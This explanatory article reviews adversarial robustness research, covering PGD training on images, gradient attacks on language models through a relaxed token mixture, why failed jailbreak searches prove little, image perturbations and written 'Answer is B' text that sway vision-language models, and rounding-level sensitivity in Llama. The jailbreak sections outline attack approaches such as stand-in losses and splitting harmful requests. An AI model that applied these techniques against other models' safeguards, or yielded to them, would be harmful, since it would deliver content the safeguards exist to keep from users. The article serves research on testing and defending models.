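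Rajput also measured the index after adding random noise to the images, and these results favour PGD training.

| Noise strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.093 | 1.215 | 1.584 | 2.468 |
| PGD training | 1.353 | 1.372 | 1.461 | 1.892 |

At noise strengths of 0.1 and above, the PGD-trained network has the lower index. Between no noise and the strongest noise, its index rises by 40%, compared with 126% for the ordinary network. Random noise has a component in every direction, so if PGD training had only shifted the sensitivity to other directions, noise should disturb the network about as much as before. At a noise strength of 0.1, the accuracy of a linear classifier applied to the last block's embeddings also fell less for the PGD-trained network, from 67.3% to 63.8%, than for the ordinary one, from 68.2% to 52.4%.

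The Jacobian measurements support the same conclusion. Rajput estimated the size of the embedding's Jacobian by changing 50 input numbers one at a time, and got 34.58 for ordinary training and 2.99 for PGD training. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the final layer could again make up for smaller embeddings. The index doesn't have this problem because it is a ratio of distances.

The theory does not establish that sensitivity increases elsewhere either, only that sensitivity in other directions "need not vanish" in a model where the label depends linearly on Gaussian inputs. The proof represents the attack as a single sign step and treats the result as one suppressed direction. PGD training, however, runs a new search each time it uses an image. If the sensitivity moved to another direction that raised the loss, later searches would tend to find that direction, and training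 would reduce the sensitivity there too.

One step of the argument also contradicts the paper's own definitions. Rajput defines an isotropy index for a direction w of length 1,

$$A(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|J\|_F^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Jw\|_2^2},$$

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, and claims that PGD training drives it towards 1 along the attacked direction. But A(w) equals 1 only when all the sensitivity lies along w. Suppressing the response along w makes the denominator smaller, so the index should rise. For network D, A along the most sensitive direction is 102/100, or 1.02. If training lowered that direction's singular value from 10 to 1, A would rise to 3.

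A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Training penalises only changes that affect the loss, so embeddings could become more sensitive in directions that the final layer ignores. That would matter to someone who reuses the embeddings for another task. Rajput's PGD comparison covers one network design, and the paper's tables for its other tasks don't include PGD training.

Evidence from other groups suggests that adversarial training makes networks more stable in most directions close to real images. It lowered the singular values measured by Roth and colleagues and the curvatures measured by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. In the experiment by Robey and colleagues, it raised the share of correctly classified images that withstand at least 99% of random perturbations in the ball from about 84% to 98%.

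Johnson and Rim tested more directly whether suppressing a few directions just moves the instability to others. They trained an MNIST network with a penalty on the output changes linked to their Householder directions, without using an attack during training. Against perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, the network was as robust as one trained with 40-step PGD. It matched one trained with three-step PGD up to 2%, and was less robust beyond that.

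If the sensitivity had moved to directions without a penalty, the attacks should have exposed it at the small budgets too. A simpler explanation for the failure at larger budgets is that the penalized directions describe the network only near the original image, where few ReLUs have switched. One could settle the question for PGD training by taking the singular directions of an ordinary network at each image and measuring how strongly a PGD-trained network responds along them.

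## What does the search show about language models?

PGD works on images because any small adjustment to the pixel values gives another valid image. A language model takes words as input, and a word like "cat" can't be changed by a small amount the way a shade of grey can. To run PGD on text, an attacker has to turn the words into adjustable numbers, and the attack may no longer work once the adjusted numbers are converted back into real words.

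### From tokens to numbers and back

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes its output from these numbers with ordinary arithmetic. PGD can therefore follow the gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it usually gives a list of numbers that belongs to no token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it those numbers directly, but no typed text produces them, so a failure found this way doesn't show that any text causes one.

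Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, instead relax the choice of token. At each position in the text, the search keeps a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives a weighted mixture of their embeddings:

$$x = \sum_t w_t\, e_t, \qquad w_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1.$$

Here e_t is the embedding of token t and w_t is its weight. The set of allowed weights, called the probability simplex, replaces the ε-ball. Its corners, where one token has all the weight, correspond to the real tokens.

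A gradient step can leave this set, so projection returns the weights to the nearest allowed point. With three tokens, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 after a step become 0.65, 0.35 and 0, because the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and replaces negative results with zero. The projection therefore tends to drop tokens with little weight. A second projection controls how evenly the weight spreads over the remaining tokens. To produce real text, the method takes the token with the most weight at each position, and it measures progress by how well that text works.

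Converting the result back to real tokens can destroy what the search has found. Suppose the search mixes two tokens at one position, with weight p on the second, and the model fails whenever 1 − 8(p − 0.5)² is positive. The gradient leads to p = 0.5, where the value is 1 and the model fails. But in real text p is either 0 or 1, and at both the value is −1, so the model doesn't fail. Saving an adversarial image to a file also rounds it, but only by up to half a brightness level per pixel, while a typical perturbation budget is 8 levels. Rounding to a real token moves the input all the way from an even mixture to a single token.

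Real texts are corners of the relaxed set, so a proof that no mixture fails would cover every text of that length. A PGD run that finds no failing mixture doesn't prove that none exists.

On small open models from 2023, the method succeeded about as often as the best search over discrete tokens, in as little as a tenth of the time. On one model, it reached 87% success in a minute per prompt, compared with 83% for the discrete search and 40% for an earlier relaxation. The attack's average loss was 0.092 without the second projection and variable text length, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were 0.014 and 0.009, so this comparison doesn't establish that the two additions help.

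In one example, the projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. Ten choices at each of 20 positions would still leave 10²⁰ possible texts, and the search tests only one per step, by taking the token with the most weight at each position. Geisler and colleagues report that the search sometimes ran for many steps before finding a better text, and that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than effective mixtures.

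### Why a failed attack is weaker evidence for text

Earlier sections described many cases in which PGD missed adversarial images. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that failed attacks on language models are even harder to interpret. They discuss jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards are supposed to prevent.

An attack on an image classifier has to stay near the original image because the right answer depends on the image. If the attack replaces a cat with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. A forbidden reply from a language model is a failure whatever the input was, so the attack doesn't have to stay near an original. Attackers have used role play, long conversations and strings of nonsense, and some also change the model's weights. Robust accuracy for images is measured within a stated ball around each image, but researchers seldom state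 a comparable limit for text.

The attacker also has no clear loss to maximise, because no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Automated attacks therefore optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply opens cooperatively. A search can succeed by this measure but produce a useless reply, or fail even though some other input would produce a harmful reply with a different opening. Researchers often use another language model to judge the replies, but many of these tests count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Geisler and colleagues measured their 87% by matching replies against fixed patterns, so that figure has the same weakness.

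Even with a stand-in loss, the search works poorly on language models. Rando and colleagues write that gradient attacks on images outperform people, but that people still outperform automated attacks on language models, citing a 2024 study for the second claim. They describe discrete optimisation of prompts as close to random search. In an image evaluation, a gradient attack that does worse than a gradient-free method is a warning that the search has failed, but this was the normal result for language models at the time.

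In the exact comparisons by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD missed up to 43% of the vulnerable images, so the contrast with images is slightly overstated when Rando and colleagues write that automated attacks on images "consistently found worst-case attacks". Unlike with language models, though, a verifier could count those misses because the ball and the loss were well defined. The results of Geisler and colleagues don't refute the argument either, because matching the best automated search on weakly protected models doesn't show that either search finds what a skilled person would.

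Many leading models also run only on their developers' servers and change without notice, so an attack that failed last month may not have been tested on the system in use today.

Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than image models, since a language model only has to avoid certain content and need not give the right answer to every altered input. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but attribute it to fewer failures on average, with hardly any improvement in the worst case. Their main complaint is that nobody can measure the worst case well, which makes their own claim about it hard to check. However, most models still produced harmful replies under attack, which supports the claim.

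Failed searches would be easier to interpret if the problem were more limited. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined problems, such as attacks confined to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence. The set of allowed inputs would still be enormous. The discrete attacks that Geisler and colleagues describe typically run the model more than 100,000 times, but a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁶ prefixes of 20 tokens, far more than any search could try.

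### Images shown to a language model

PGD can run on the image input of a vision-language model without any relaxation. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used it to lower the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, so accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to robustness.

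A search for wrong answers misses changes inside the model that don't affect the answer. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured such changes by editing images in ordinary ways and comparing the model's final-layer states before and after. Their main tests used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, and multiple-choice questions about 14,000 images. The model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly on unedited images. The last column gives the average internal shift as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images.

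| Edit | Answers that changed | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the image sideways by up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Rotating it by 30° | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Writing text such as "Answer is B" on it | 19.2% | 77.7% |

The written text always named an option the model had not chosen. About four fifths of the answers stayed the same, but on average the model's internal state moved most of the way to the state produced by an unrelated image.

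The average shift was 0.177 in cosine distance, which is 0 for states that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. This average includes the images whose answers changed, but they are unlikely to explain it alone. If the states behind unchanged answers had not moved, the others would have had to move by 0.92 on average, four times the distance between unrelated images.

A bigger problem is that the 77.7% comes from states recorded while the model answered in its own words, so a differently worded answer counts as a shift even if it means the same thing. States recorded just before the answer begins avoid this problem. Written text moved these states by 0.134 when the model saw only the question and by 0.082 when it also saw the options. Moving the image sideways shifted them by 0.011 and 0.005 in the same two cases. So text moves the internal state much more than a small displacement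 does, but the comparison with unrelated images probably exaggerates how far text moves it.

This movement may not be a fault, either, since a model that reads well ought to represent new words written on an image. Another model, Gemma-3-4B, also makes it hard to treat the size of the shift as a measure of instability. Written text changed 20.3% of its answers, about as many as for Qwen3-VL-2B, but its internal shift was only 18% of the distance between unrelated images.

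These edits don't come from a gradient search, and rotating an image by 30° takes it far outside the usual ε-ball. Wani and colleagues also ran PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and it succeeded more than 79% of the time. But that attack targeted the answers, so it doesn't show how far the internal states can move within the budget while the answer stays the same.

An attacker can search for internal changes directly by using a different loss. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues maximised the difference between the internal states for the clean and altered images, while also pushing the states towards the directions that selected layers weaken most. Their ℓ∞ budgets were 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They asked three models to describe 100 images and measured how much each description changed. Every attack had 1,000 gradient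 steps, and theirs changed the descriptions more than the rival attacks did, including those that targeted the model's output.

Measured by shared wording, the attack's advantage over the strongest rival was between 31% and 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, but at most about 3% on Gemma 3. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the group chose the layers that made the attack strongest on a separate set of images. An ordinary image file also could not store most perturbations of this size exactly.

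### Perturbations near the limit of the arithmetic

Language models can also respond to changes far smaller than any attack would use. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny perturbations to the input embeddings of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. They counted any change in the stored digits of this state as a change in output, even if the model still chose the same next token.

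For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues looked along each of the Jacobian's 4,096 singular directions for the largest perturbation that left every digit of the output unchanged. Its length was of order 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction, with an average of 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and occasional values up to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Judging by the singular values, the output should be far less sensitive to the last direction than to the first. The largest singular value was 615.3, the 50th was 31.1 and the last was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰ should move the output by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ if it is along the first direction and by 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ if it is along the last.

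The paper's text overstates how much this threshold varies. In a separate test, the researchers measured the threshold at 1,000 angles in the plane of the first two singular directions. The text says it varies by four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but the smallest and largest thresholds reported are 1.80 × 10⁻¹¹ and 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 3.9, and the figure's caption also gives a factor of 4. The paper also gives the range of the singular values as five orders of magnitude in some places and six in another, although the values above span about eleven. Both corrections strengthen the main finding, because the threshold varies much less than stated and the singular values vary much more.

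The thresholds may be slightly too high. The researchers increased the perturbation's length until the output changed, then repeatedly halved the interval between the last length that had no effect and the first that did. This procedure could have missed a smaller length at which the output changed briefly before returning to its original value.

### Constant, rounding-dominated and signal-dominated

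The thresholds are similar because computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number near 0.01 has neighbours about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ away, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to it changes nothing. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰ can alter only embedding entries smaller than about 0.002. Whether it alters any of them depends more on how close they are to a rounding point than on the Jacobian.

Islam and colleagues measure sensitivity along a direction v of length 1 as the change in output per unit of perturbation:

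$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x+\varepsilon v) - f(x)\|_2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here ε is the length of the perturbation and f(x) is the final hidden state. In exact arithmetic, D approaches ‖Jv‖ as ε shrinks. In the real program, it goes through three regimes:

- In the constant regime, rounding removes the perturbation and D is exactly zero.
- In the rounding-dominated regime, which the paper calls chaotic, the perturbation changes a few stored digits. Later calculations then round differently, and these differences can grow from layer to layer.
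- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough for its own effect to exceed that of rounding, and the singular values matter again.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose perturbations shorter than 10⁻¹⁰ have no effect, and that any longer one causes a rounding error of length r = 10⁻⁴ in the output, perpendicular to the change that the Jacobian predicts. Along a direction with singular value σ, the sensitivity above the threshold is then

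$$D = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + (r/\varepsilon)^2}.$$

| Length of perturbation | D along the 1st direction | D along the 50th | D along the 4,096th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 623 | 105 | 100 |
| 10⁻³ | 615 | 31 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the output has moved by only 0.0001, and D is large because ε is so small. Someone measuring D would wrongly conclude that the model is extremely sensitive in every direction. The signal-dominated regime also starts at different lengths in different directions. Along the first direction, the two effects are equal at a length of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

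The measurements on the real model follow the same pattern. Perturbations along very different singular directions grew in nearly the same way from layer to layer when ε was 10⁻¹⁰, but stronger singular directions produced larger changes when ε was 0.1. The researchers also increased the perturbation in tiny steps on 100 prompts from each of two test sets. Most steps had no effect and a few caused small, sudden jumps, so the median change per unit of perturbation was zero while the means were 3.8 million and 8.8 million.

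These jumps hardly affected the model's choice of next token. The top token's score led the second by about 0.6 on average for one set of prompts and 0.5 for the other, and even the smallest leads during the test averaged about the same. Rounding determined the top token only when the researchers constructed an input where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. Over a grid of perturbations to that input, up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions, about 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. The share was nearly the same when one of the two directions was the weakest of all 4,096.

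Near-ties can make a model's answers hard to reproduce. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the token chosen in a near-tie and then everything that follows. Islam and colleagues suggest this explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% that other researchers reported for systems of several cooperating models. They didn't run any such system, so this is still a hypothesis.

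### Averaging out the rounding

Rounding also spoils attempts to measure the singular values from small perturbations. When Islam and colleagues estimated the sensitivity along the first singular direction from a single comparison, they got a value above 900, although the largest singular value is 615.3. They then added small random perturbations v_j, of size 10⁻⁹, to both inputs and averaged the outputs before comparing them:

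$$D_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x+\varepsilon v+v_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x+v_j) \right\|_2.$$

With ten samples, the estimate fell to about 600, and stayed there with 100 and 4,000. The paper says this happens because rounding errors are non-deterministic. But on fixed hardware with a fixed order of operations, the same input gives the same errors every time. The added noise makes the errors differ between samples, so they largely cancel in the average while the effect of εv remains. Attackers average gradients over a defence's random choices for the same reason.

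The recovered value shows that the Jacobian correctly describes the function the model would compute in exact arithmetic. A single measurement at a tiny scale also includes rounding error.

A PGD budget also doesn't help describe the rounding-dominated regime, because it only limits the size of the perturbation, usually at a much larger scale. Even in the experiment with ε = 0.1, the perturbation was about a billion times larger than the threshold. With a budget of 10⁻⁹, PGD would follow a gradient that has little to do with how the program responds at that scale, and a random direction would change the output about as much. Below the threshold, PGD would find no change in the output.

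The rounding results likewise don't show how well a model resists attacks with ordinary budgets. At those budgets, an attack's success depends on how far it moves the scores compared with the correct answer's lead, and rounding has almost no effect unless that lead is already close to zero. Two models could have the same threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ even if one withstands PGD at a budget of 8 and the other fails on every image.

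Changing the precision separates the two effects. Islam and colleagues found that the three regimes move to larger perturbations in BFloat16, a 16-bit format, and to smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic. The spacing between neighbouring numbers is about 500 million times finer in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so the threshold should fall by a similar factor. But an adversarial image that changes the answer by a clear margin would almost certainly still change it in 64-bit arithmetic.
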